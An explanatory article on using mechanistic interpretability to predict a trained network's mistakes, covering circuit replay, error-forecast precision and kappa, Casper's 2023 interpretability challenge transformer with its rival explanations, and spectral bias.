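# Using mechanistic explanations to predict where a trained network will make mistakes

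## What would count as predicting a network's mistakes from its mechanism?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's answers on a collection of examples are close to the right ones. The resulting network often works very well, but the people who built it usually cannot say how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the computation inside trained networks. A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's internal parts compute its output, precisely enough that evidence could show the description to be wrong.

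*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Arbitrary inputs include the ones the network gets wrong, so this definition comes close to requiring that we can predict mistakes. How well anyone can do this is an empirical question, but the answer also depends a good deal on what "predicting a mistake" means, and researchers use the phrase for several different things.

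### Classifiers, margins and boundaries

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Suppose a classifier takes two whole numbers between 0 and 99 and must answer "yes" if they add up to 100 or more, and "no" otherwise. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights using a set of pairs called the training data. The network's builders keep other pairs, called held-out data, to check whether it has learned the rule or only memorised examples. Held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs are in-distribution. A pair such as (350, −12) is out-of-distribution, because the training data contain no numbers like these.

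For each input, the classifier computes a score, called a logit, for every class and answers with the class that has the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Suppose the network gives the pair (60, 45) a score of 2.1 for "yes" and 1.4 for "no", and the correct answer is "yes". The margin is 0.7, and the network is right. If it gives the same scores to (60, 35), where the correct answer is "no", the margin is −0.7 and the network is wrong.

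The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. On a grid of all the pairs, the correct boundary here is a straight diagonal line. The trained network's boundary will stray to either side of that diagonal, and its errors are the pairs between the two lines.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) analysed the mechanism behind one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Their example is a convenient introduction to a transformer's components. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

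The model first turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for it. Layer after layer then reads those numbers and adds to them. Two sorts of component do the work:

- An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Some heads at the final "to", for instance, look back at the names and copy one of them forward.
- An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at a single position without looking at the others.

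GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, 26 of these heads together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

Such a subset of components, together with the claim that it carries out a given task, is called a circuit. To test a circuit on its own, researchers ablate the components outside it. Ablating a component means replacing its activity to see what depends on it. Zero ablation sets the activity to zero, mean ablation replaces it with an average, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activity on another input. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appears where but keeps the information that a name is present. With the rest of the model ablated this way, their 26 heads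 preserved 87% of the average gap between the scores of the two names.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, describes a more demanding test. The test swaps every activation that an explanation treats as interchangeable and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains. Suppose that, according to the explanation, one component checks whether the first number of the input exceeds 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check. If the explanation is right, replacing the component's activation on one input with its activation on the other should not harm the network's performance.

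Both tests usually end in an average over many inputs, but researchers have scored circuits with two different aims, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. One aim is to find the components that help the network do the task. The other is to find every component with a marked effect on the answer, including those that push it the wrong way. The difference matters for predicting errors because a circuit built for the first aim may well leave out the parts that cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues did find heads that push against the correct name, and kept them in their circuit.

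### Four different feats

**Replay** means running a simplified version of the network on an input to see whether it gives the same answer, right or wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) replayed several circuits and measured correct agreement, which is how often a circuit gives the network's answer when the network is right, and error agreement, which is the same rate when the network is wrong. On the Mary-and-John task, with only the two names as candidates, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. Under mean ablation, four circuits had correct agreement between 97.3% and 99.5%, but error agreement between 11.4% and 41.7%. So the circuits chose the right name in most of the cases where GPT-2 small chose the wrong one.

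Replay requires running the circuit on each input to learn whether that input is risky. A list of the results does not by itself describe what the errors have in common.

**A region forecast** names a set of inputs, in terms a person can check, and predicts that the errors fall there. Redwood Research's other example is a small transformer that labels strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. By their account, two of its heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equally many of each kind, and another head checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened. An explanation that missed this last head would imply that the network wrongly accepts every unbalanced string that passes the first two checks, such as "())(()". Redwood Research make the general point that a hypothesis implies the model will be wrong wherever the rule in the hypothesis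 disagrees with the right label. In this case the forecast would be false, and testing a handful of strings would be enough to show it. A region forecast also seems possible for the one-layer transformer that Stephen Casper set as an interpretability puzzle in 2023, whose errors lay along curved boundaries.

**A rule forecast** predicts which rule a network will follow on a new kind of input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could reach perfect accuracy by counting or by tracking the nesting. The two rules give different answers only on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but are not properly nested. Li and colleagues used where each network's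 attention heads pointed on familiar strings to forecast which rule it would follow on these new ones.

The forecast here is whether a whole network will count or track nesting. If its users wanted it to track nesting, a counting network will be wrong on essentially all of the new strings. Li and colleagues compare the aim to the engineering tolerances that come with a well-understood instrument. They also found that some of the heads that indicate which rule a network follows work against that rule, so an internal clue can help predict behaviour without being the mechanism that produces it.

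A **constructed input** is one that a researcher builds to make the network fail if the explanation is right. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model which discards the repeated name should make more mistakes when both names repeat. When they added a sentence with a second mention of Mary, the correct answer, GPT-2 small's preference for the wrong name rose from 0.7% of cases to 23.4%. An extra mention of John, the name already repeated, left it at 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the rise. The model still favoured the correct name in roughly three cases out of four, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these inputs without knowing the circuit.

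Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did something similar in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had traced how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Certain attention heads attend from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model count characters. The researchers noticed that these heads sometimes attend instead to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, even though the line was no longer than before. When they tried 180 two-character strings in the same places, most disrupted the prediction only moderately. The few that disrupted it a lot were mostly code-like, and strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to be more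 disruptive.

Constructed inputs provide vivid evidence, but they don't show how many of a network's everyday mistakes have the same cause. In the GPT-2 case, for example, the correct name occurs only once in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, so repetition of that name cannot explain any of the 884 errors.

### An error rate is not an error location

An explanation might correctly imply that a network will be wrong 2% of the time and still be useless for finding which inputs it gets wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared the errors of image-recognition networks with those of people. They argued that a similar number of errors is weak evidence that two systems solve a task in the same way, and that the errors also have to fall on the same inputs.

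Raw agreement is a poor guide to that, because accurate systems agree most of the time whatever they do. If one system is right with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, and their errors have nothing to do with each other, they will be both right or both wrong on a fraction

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of the inputs. For two systems that are each right 98% of the time this comes to 96.08%. Nearly all of it is shared success. In 1,000 inputs they would share, on average, less than half an error.

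Geirhos and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest value that difference could take. Social scientists call the result Cohen's kappa: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). A kappa of 0 means that the two systems agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. Two systems that each make 20 errors on 1,000 inputs, 10 of them in common, agree on 98% of inputs and have a kappa of about 0.49. If they had no errors in common, they would still agree on 96% of inputs, but kappa would be just below 0.

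The same problem occurs with circuits. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their circuits' outputs so that the overall error rate matched the model's, but this did not reliably reproduce the model's particular wrong answers. Such an adjustment can make a circuit err more often without making it err on the same inputs as the model.

Even a perfect match of errors would not establish how a network works. Geirhos and colleagues mention Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard sorting programs that return identical lists by different steps. Two systems that use the same method must make the same errors, but two that use different methods might also do so.

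### Why the forecast has to come first

Anyone who already has a list of errors can nearly always find something the errors share. Say a network makes 20 errors on 1,000 inputs, and an analyst checks 200 properties, each true of a tenth of the inputs and unrelated to the errors. A typical property will cover two of the errors, but by chance about two of the 200 properties should cover six or more. Each of those will look like a region where the network fails at least three times as often as usual, and it is rarely hard to invent a mechanistic explanation for it.

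An error forecast is a set of inputs on which an explanation implies that the network will be wrong, fixed before anyone looks at the network's errors on them. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the usual machine-learning sense of "prediction", a model's output, from the scientific sense, an expectation that follows from a theory under stated conditions and can turn out false. They contrast scientific prediction with summarising performance after the fact. They ask that claims about a network's insides be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none of the four common families of method that they rate meets all three demands. Sharkey and colleagues similarly complain that the field has often treated hypotheses about a component's role as conclusions.

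Researchers can still study as many errors as they like while working out the explanation, provided they score it on fresh inputs. Mueller and colleagues enforce this separation by keeping one set of test data private. Researchers submit their circuits, and the benchmark's organisers run them on the private data. For the Mary-and-John task, the private sentences use names and objects that appear in none of the public ones. Zhang and colleagues add that the split between test inputs the model gets right and those it gets wrong should stay fixed across every circuit, size and type of ablation, so that all the scores refer to the same errors.

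### The arithmetic of a forecast

With two classes, an explanation that gives an answer for every input also gives an error forecast, which is the set of inputs where the explanation's answer differs from the right answer. Making this forecast requires knowing the right answers, which is one reason so much of this work uses artificial tasks. The forecast can be judged by its precision, the fraction of forecast inputs on which the network is wrong, and its recall, the fraction of the network's errors that the forecast contains.

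Let the network be wrong on a fraction *e* of inputs, and let the explanation disagree with the network on a fraction *d*. There are only two possible answers, so wherever the network is right and the explanation disagrees with it, the explanation must be wrong, and the input goes into the forecast as a false alarm. Wherever the network is wrong and the explanation disagrees, the explanation must be right, and the forecast misses that error. If the forecast catches every error, there are no misses, and all the disagreements are false alarms. The forecast set then has size *e* + *d*, of which *e* is real:

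precision = *e* / (*e* + *d*).

Suppose a network makes 20 errors on 1,000 inputs, and an explanation of the network disagrees with its output on 50. The explanation matches the network on 95% of inputs, but it predicts errors on 70 inputs and the network is wrong on only 20 of them, a precision of 29%.

That is the favourable case. The same 50 disagreements could fall on other inputs without changing overall agreement. The table compares three explanations that match the network equally often, and adds a fourth "explanation", which simply claims that the network always gives the right answer.

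| Where the disagreements fall | Agreement | Inputs in forecast | Real errors caught | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on inputs the network gets right | 95% | 70 | 20 | 29% | 100% | 0.43 |
| 40 on inputs it gets right, 10 on its errors | 95% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 30 on inputs it gets right, 20 on its errors | 95% | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.02 |
| "The network is always right" | 98% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 |

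The last row has the highest agreement of the four, and it contains no information about errors whatever.

Correct agreement and error agreement carry what the single percentage loses. In a two-class task recall simply is error agreement, since there is only one way to be wrong. Write *A*ok for correct agreement and *A*err for error agreement, and the general formula is

precision = *e* · *A*err / [*e* · *A*err + (1 − *e*)(1 − *A*ok)].

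Because errors are rare, (1 − *e*) is close to 1, and even a tiny shortfall in correct agreement produces many false alarms. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has 99.5% correct agreement and 15.2% error agreement under mean ablation, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. With 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, it would catch roughly 130 errors and raise about 500 false alarms, a precision of about one in five. Its overall agreement with GPT-2 small is about 98.8%, slightly lower than the 99.1% achieved by the bare rule "name the person mentioned once".

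With more than two classes, an explanation can correctly predict that a network will fail on an input without predicting which wrong answer it will give. For example, the network might answer 41 to 73 − 31 when the explanation gives 52 and the correct answer is 42. Zhang and colleagues count this as a disagreement, because error agreement requires the same wrong answer. They suggest separately reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

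Whether 29% precision is good enough depends on the use. Picking inputs at random would find an error only 2% of the time, so a list of 70 cases that contains all 20 errors is useful to someone who can check them by hand. It is much less useful for telling a user which answers to distrust, since five in seven warnings would be false. To reach 50% precision without missing an error, the explanation must agree with the network on at least 98% of inputs, which means disagreeing no more often than the network makes mistakes. To reach 90% precision, it can disagree on at most two inputs in 1,000.

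A mechanistic forecast also has to beat a simpler one before the mechanism deserves credit. Zhang and colleagues note that errors may concentrate where margins are small, and anyone can compute the gap between a network's two highest scores on any input without an explanation or the right answer. The simpler forecast is therefore to mark the 70 inputs with the narrowest gaps.

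## Why did one small transformer fail at curved boundaries but not at stripes?

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, published two trained networks and challenged other researchers to find the secret rule used to label each one's training data. One of them is a transformer small enough that anyone can run it on every possible input and list all its mistakes. The mistakes form an odd pattern, and there are two rival mechanistic explanations of the network, so it is a good test of how much an explanation helps locate errors.

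In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that he wanted tasks the solvers could not pick for themselves. He thought much of the field had studied models and tasks chosen because the available methods would work on them.

### The image puzzle

The other network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule labeled each picture by how close it was to one particular picture of the digit 1. Pictures very close to it or very far from it got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

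Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that in a layer of 200 neurons, 48 responded to pictures resembling the reference picture, 31 responded to pictures resembling its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. If either active group fired strongly enough, the network output 1. They tested this explanation by causal scrubbing, and 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper counted the result as a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

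The explanation is less useful for predicting errors. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's written rule matched the network's label on 96.2% of pictures. The network labels 95.6% of test pictures correctly, and they thought its mistakes plausibly accounted for the mismatch. If so, their rule is right where the network is wrong, so it predicts few of the network's errors. A perfect copy of Casper's rule would predict none of them.

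### The number puzzle

The challenge transformer takes two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It got 97.27% of the other half right, which leaves about 174 errors there. Over all the pairs it is 98.6% accurate, which leaves about 180 errors, so nearly all the errors are on pairs it was not trained on.

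Casper drew the correct labels as a grid, with one row for each *x* and with *y* running from left to right. The grid has irregular horizontal stripes interrupted by curves. The network learned the stripes very well, and its mistakes seemed to occur only near the curved boundaries.

The labelling program, which Casper published after the contest, keeps a running total *z* that starts at 0:

1. If *x*² < 200√*y*, add 3.
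2. If *y*² < 600√*x*, subtract 2.
3. Raise *x* to the power 1.5, drop the decimals and take the remainder after dividing by 8. Subtract 5 from that remainder and add the result to *z*.
4. If *y* < 133 − *x* and *z* is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if *z* is negative, and 1 otherwise.

Step 3 makes the stripes. It uses only *x*, so it adds the same number to every pair in a row. That number changes irregularly from one row to the next, which is why neighbouring rows can look quite different. Only the three inequalities use *y*, so a label can change within a row only where one of them starts or stops being true.

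| *x* | Remainder in step 3 | Added in step 3 | Step 1 applies from | Step 2 applies up to | Labels along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | +2 | *y* = 1 | *y* = 43 | all 1 |
| 38 | 2 | −3 | *y* = 53 | *y* = 60 | 1, then 0 for *y* = 53–60, then 1 |
| 40 | 4 | −1 | *y* = 65 | *y* = 61 | 0 up to *y* = 64, then 1 |
| 42 | 0 | −5 | *y* = 78 | *y* = 62 | 0, then 1 for *y* = 63–77, then 0 |

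Row 38 shows how the steps interact. Up to *y* = 52, the total is −2 − 3 = −5, which is low enough for step 4 to apply. Step 4 raises the total to 0.5, so the answer is 1. From *y* = 53 to 60, step 1 adds 3, so the total is −2. That is too high for step 4 to apply but still negative, so the answer is 0. From *y* = 61 on, step 2 stops subtracting, the total reaches 0, and the answer is 1 again.

Working through all 113 rows by hand gives 43 that never change, 50 that change once and 20 that change twice. Of the 90 changes, 37 lie on the curve in step 1, 37 on the curve in step 2 and 16 on the boundary in step 4, which is the straight line *x* + *y* = 133.

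The program alone suggests why the stripes were easier. The training data includes about 56 pairs from each row, and in a row with a single label, all of them are evidence for that label. Far fewer pairs help locate a switch between labels. In row 40, for example, the labels at *y* = 20 and *y* = 100 don't show whether the answer changes at 60 or at 65. Only training pairs close to the switch can show that, and half of the pairs there are missing from the training data.

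We can make a region forecast from this reasoning without looking inside the network. Errors should fall near switches, and rows without a switch should have none. The known errors fit this forecast. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Rick Goldstein, an independent researcher, reports that the network makes no mistakes on rows of one label, some on rows with one switch and generally more on rows with two. Being near a curve evidently isn't enough to cause mistakes, since both curves pass through row 10, where the label doesn't change and the network makes no mistakes.

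Goldstein already knew where the errors were when he wrote this, so it describes them rather than predicting them. A mechanistic explanation of this network still has to do better than this simple account.

### Two scores joined by AND

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also partly solved this puzzle. The transformer has eight attention heads, and how much each head takes from *x* and from *y* normally varies with the input. They replaced these amounts with their averages over all pairs. The simplified network still gave the same answer as the original on 92.9% of pairs.

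Fixing the attention makes the rest much easier to analyse, because the activity that reaches the MLP is then the sum of a constant, a list of numbers that depends only on *x*, and a list that depends only on *y*. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found two directions in this activity that determine most of the network's answers. The position along each direction is an additive score, the sum of one number for *x* and one for *y*. The network answers 1 if both scores exceed their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. On this account, the MLP mostly computes the AND of these two conditions.

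When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn read the two scores from the original network's own activity, the AND reproduced 97.4% of its answers. When they computed the scores from *x* and *y* with attention fixed, agreement fell to 91.5%. Four lists of about 113 numbers therefore capture most of what the network does, but they found no equations in those lists. They concluded that the network had memorised its training data in compressed form and labelled the remaining pairs by interpolation. They also concluded that nobody could read Casper's program off the weights because the network had never learned it.

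They also applied causal scrubbing. They replaced each score with one from another input on the same side of the threshold, scrambled everything outside the two directions, and made the further swaps that an AND permits. The scrubbed network gave the same label as the original on about 94% of inputs. This is good evidence for the step from the scores to the answer. The swaps did not test how the scores depend on *x* and *y*, and the drop from 97.4% to 91.5% suggests that the account loses most of its accuracy there.

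Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspected that the varying attention acts like noise, slightly shifting the scores. They predicted that the fixed-attention network would make mistakes where a score is close to its threshold, and a plot matched the prediction. But the plot shows the mistakes of this simplified network, which gets 7.3% of pairs wrong, not those of the original, which gets 1.4% wrong. Almost any classifier that compares a score with a threshold will make mistakes near the threshold, so the match is only weak evidence for these two scores in particular.

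### Row patterns and cut-off points

Goldstein thought the network did contain a coherent algorithm. Every row follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0–1–0 or 1–0–1. A row's pattern and cut-off points determine the label of every pair in it. Row 30, for example, switches from 0 to 1 at 20.5. One neuron could fire when *y* is above 20.5 and push the output towards 1, while another fires when *y* is below 20.5 and pushes it towards 0.

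Goldstein found neurons that behave roughly like this. Most of the influential ones belong to four families, which push the output toward 1 along a whole row, toward 1 on the right of a row, toward 0 on the left, or toward 0 on the right. He kept one neuron from each family, out of 1,024 in the layer, and zeroed out the other neurons and everything else that feeds the output. Together, the four neurons gave the same answer as the full network on 98.7% of pairs.

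The 98.7% is high, but the four neurons receive their input from the intact network, including all of its attention, so the test replays the network's last step rather than predicting from *x* and *y*. The four neurons also do badly on rows with two switches, which Goldstein calls "quite a mess". The full network tends to make most of its mistakes on those rows, so the four-neuron summary is least accurate on the rows that matter most for predicting errors.

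Goldstein also disputes that attention is mostly noise. Replacing all eight heads with their averages gives the 92.9% agreement that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found. Leaving only head 2 intact raises it to 97.1%, and leaving heads 2 and 4 intact raises it to 98.9%. Leaving only one of the other six intact makes almost no difference. Head 2 attends to *y* more than the others do, and his working hypothesis is that it carries a noisy version of *y* to the position where the network gives its answer.

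To measure how much information about each number gets there, Goldstein trained a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the inputs from the network's activity. The probe recovered *x* every time but *y* only 78% of the time. He found the perfect score for *x* suspicious but could not find a fault in his code. Perhaps the network represents the row accurately, and hence the row's pattern, but represents the position along the row only roughly. It would then label the stripes correctly but misplace the points along a row where the label switches.

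In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), Goldstein had already tried to test this idea by setting a transformer's weights by hand so that it worked the way he proposed. For row 40, the network stores the cut-off 64.5 and subtracts it from *y*, so the result is negative when *y* is 64 or less and positive when *y* is 65 or more. His original plan failed on some rows with two switches because the votes from the middle of a row outweighed those from its ends. After he gave the votes from the ends more weight, the network reproduced every label.

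Goldstein then added random noise to the hand-built network's *y* values, and errors appeared near the boundaries, as in the trained network. This was bound to happen, because in any network that compares *y* with stored cut-offs, a small disturbance to *y* can change the answer only near a cut-off. The real test is whether the finer pattern of errors matches. Goldstein calls the match "a mixed bag" and the comparison unscientific. Many of the errors looked similar in the two networks, but those in at least one area did not.

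Another comparison made him less confident. A linear readout of the activity after attention predicted 85.2% of the trained network's answers but only 75.5% of the hand-built network's. Changing how the hand-built network combined *x* and *y* raised its figure to 84.0%, but he was unsure whether the trained network combines them that way.

### How well could either explanation forecast the errors?

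Neither side published separate figures for agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors, but the overall figures are enough to calculate precision as *e* / (*e* + *d*).

The network's error rate *e* is 1.4%. The two additive scores disagree with the network on 8.5% of pairs, so their precision is at best 1.4 / 9.9, or 14%. Goldstein's four neurons disagree with it on 1.3% of pairs, so their precision would be 1.4 / 2.7, or 52%, if they reproduced every error. But they might reproduce as few as 13 of the network's roughly 179 errors, because nearly all of the 166 or so pairs on which they disagree with it could be among those errors.

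The fixed-attention network allows a better estimate. It is wrong on 7.3% of pairs, the original is wrong on 1.4%, and the two disagree on 7.1%. Because there are only two possible answers, the networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so both must be wrong on the same 0.8% or so of pairs. The fixed-attention network therefore reproduces a little over half of the original's errors, but it is also wrong on about 6.5% of pairs that the original gets right.

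| Stand-in for the network | Agreement with it | Pairs marked as errors | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's labelling program | 98.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-attention network | 92.9% | about 930 | about 100 (11%) |
| Two scores joined by AND | 91.5% | about 1,260 if it catches every error | about 180 (14%) |
| Goldstein's four neurons | 98.7% | about 345 if they catch every error | about 180 (52%) |

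Picking pairs at random would find an error 1.4% of the time, so 11% is a real improvement. But it is probably no better than the common-sense method of checking the pair on each side of each of the 90 switches. That gives at most 180 pairs, and it would be surprising if fewer than 11% of them were errors. Nobody appears to have published how many of them are, or to have checked how many errors are among the pairs where the network's two scores are closest.

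The same gap makes it hard to tell which explanation is better. Goldstein, commenting on a forum as RGRGRG, wrote that there is no great way to compare the two or even to know how different they are. One way to compare them would be to run both on the network's roughly 180 errors.

### What the two accounts rule out

Each explanation also has consequences that are not stated in its published description. The ones below are inferences from those descriptions, and nobody seems to have tested them on this network.

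Suppose each of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's scores only rises or only falls as *y* increases. Within a row, each score then passes its threshold on one side of a single point. Because both scores must pass to give a 1, the 1s in a row form one unbroken run, so the mechanism can produce row 42 (0–1–0) but not row 38 (1–0–1).

They never claimed that their scores rise or fall steadily, and a score that dips in the middle could produce a row like 38. But there is a stronger objection that covers additive scores of any shape. These are the correct labels for nine pairs:

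| | *y* = 10 | *y* = 55 | *y* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *x* = 38 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *x* = 47 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every 0 must come from a score that fails to exceed its threshold. Suppose the same score, *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) with threshold *t*, fails for both (30, 10) and (38, 55). Adding the two failures gives

*f*(30) + *g*(10) + *f*(38) + *g*(55) ≤ 2*t*.

The pairs (30, 55) and (38, 10) have the label 1, so the same score must exceed *t* for both of them. Adding those gives

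*f*(30) + *g*(55) + *f*(38) + *g*(10) > 2*t*.

This is impossible because the left-hand sides are the same four numbers, so the two 0s must have different scores. The same argument applies to any two of the three 0s in the table, so all three must have different scores, but the explanation has only two scores.

The two-score account must therefore give a wrong label to at least one of these nine pairs. If the network also gets that pair wrong, the account has correctly predicted a mistake. If the network gets all nine right, which seems more likely given that (30, 10) and (47, 100) are far from any switch, it must be using something the account leaves out. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn acknowledge that further directions would add more filters. In their scrubbing tests, keeping a third direction intact raised the share of surviving labels from 97.1% to 99.3%.

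If *y* is noisy, as Goldstein suggests, and the noise is the same in every row, errors should instead line up in columns. For example, if the network always treats *y* = 66 as 63, it should be wrong at *y* = 66 in every row with a cut-off between 63 and 66, which means rows 40, 44, 45, 47, 50 and 52. A general bias towards one answer could not produce the same column, because some of these rows change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. If the errors don't line up this way, either the noise in *y* depends on *x* or Goldstein's idea is wrong.

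If the errors come from switches within rows, not from curvature, they should also appear along the straight line *x* + *y* = 133. That line has 16 of the 90 switches, so it would have about 32 of the 180 errors if they were spread evenly across switches. Casper's impression from the picture was that errors occur only near curved boundaries, which is evidence against this explanation, though weaker than a count would be. Goldstein noticed that one of his four neurons overshoots the straight line, but another neuron might correct for that before the network answers.

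He also saw that the network had learned one segment of a curve as something closer to a vertical line. The segment appears to belong to the step 2 boundary, which moves only from *y* = 70 to *y* = 78 between rows 69 and 103. A network that used one fixed cut-off for all those rows would make a few errors in many of them, and in that sense the curve would cause the errors. But a curve in the picture isn't necessarily hard for the network, because it receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols with no built-in order.

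Interpolation can also be tested by comparing the network with a rule that gives each held-out pair the label of the nearest training pair in its row. If Casper chose the training half at random, there will be an average of one held-out pair between each switch and the nearest training pair on each side. The rule puts the cut-off in the middle of that gap and gets about two-thirds of a pair wrong per switch, or roughly 60 pairs in all. The network gets about 174 held-out pairs wrong, nearly three times as many. So if it interpolates, it does so much less accurately than someone who can see which numbers are neighbours.

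Later work on other networks gives the noisy-order idea some support. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) examines a small transformer that has to identify the larger of two numbers. Its errors occur mostly when the larger number comes first. Part of the network's internal representation of each number encodes that number's place in the learned order, and on these pairs that part predicted which answers would be right with an AUC of 0.993. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The difference between the two numbers, a baseline that requires no access to the network, had an AUC of 0.979, so the learned order made about a third as many ranking mistakes. This kind of comparison is missing for the challenge transformer.

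*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) trains a one-layer transformer to compare neighbouring items in a hidden order, then measures how nearly the items' embeddings lie along a line and how well their positions on it match their true ranks. Applying these measurements to the challenge transformer would test more directly whether it can count along *y*. Goldstein found that *y*'s contributions to three of his four neurons rise or fall only roughly with *y*. He suggested training the network for longer, or on all the pairs, to see whether the contributions would become smoother, but had not done so.

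### Does it matter that nobody recovered the program?

Casper declared the number puzzle solved, but "with an asterisk" because the program was missing. He also said he would have liked to know why the errors clustered at curved boundaries when the network had done so well on the stripes, and wrote that this question "remains unsolved". When Goldstein's account appeared some weeks later, Casper replied that it seemed to get a little closer to an answer.

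Casper takes the missing program as a warning, because he thinks the field's choice of convenient examples has encouraged the belief that networks work by learning programs. If networks mostly interpolate instead, then researchers who search for neat algorithms are looking for the wrong thing, and even an excellent account of a network may teach them little about the subject the network was trained on. He therefore expects very limited progress toward thorough explanations of large, realistic models.

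Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reply that the purpose was to find out what the network does, and that they found out most of it. They did not expect Casper's program to improve their predictions of the network's behaviour. The program does improve overall agreement, matching the network on 98.6% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for their two scores. As they expected, though, it does not help predict the network's errors, because it never predicts any.

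Goldstein questions whether we have to choose between the two descriptions, since a network could have a coherent algorithm for row patterns and still interpolate to place the cut-offs. *Deep learning as program synthesis* disagrees with Casper much more strongly. It proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs that explain the data, and it cites networks in which researchers have found algorithm-like structure. One transformer trained on half the output of a deliberately awkward program can't settle that dispute. The program's thresholds and constants are arbitrary, and many slightly different programs would fit the same training pairs equally well, so even a learner that searched for simple programs could have found one with the right stripes and slightly different boundaries.

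## Does spectral bias predict which parts of a pattern a network gets wrong?

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. These networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. This tendency, called spectral bias, is one of the best-supported facts about training, but it seems to predict the opposite of what the challenge transformer does.

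In Casper's grid the stripes vary rapidly (row 73 is all 1 and row 74 is all 0), while the curves are smooth. Someone who knew about spectral bias and saw the grid would probably have predicted errors in the stripes, not near the curves.

The forecast fails because the picture shows the integers in order, but the network had no access to that order when training began.

### Slow waves first

We can write almost any function as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Frequency here means how quickly the function's output changes as its input changes, not how much fine detail a picture contains. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of sin(*x*) + sin(2*x*). A network learning this function first produces something close to sin(*x*) and adds the faster wave, sin(2*x*), later.

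Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) made the effect well known with an experiment in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with six layers of 256 neurons to reproduce a sum of ten waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. When they randomly shifted the weights after training, the high-frequency waves degraded much more than the low-frequency ones.

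They then added artificial noise to the training labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Slowly varying noise harmed the network's performance on clean labels, but rapidly varying noise hardly affected the best performance it reached, because the network fitted the real pattern before fitting the noise.

Xu and colleagues found the same order on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, including when they used VGG16, a fairly large image network. They also solved an equation from physics with a network and with the Jacobi method, an older numerical technique. The Jacobi method fitted the fast waves first, so the order depends on the procedure as well as the target. Networks do badly on the parity function, whose answer flips whenever any one input bit flips. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the function's lack of slow components.

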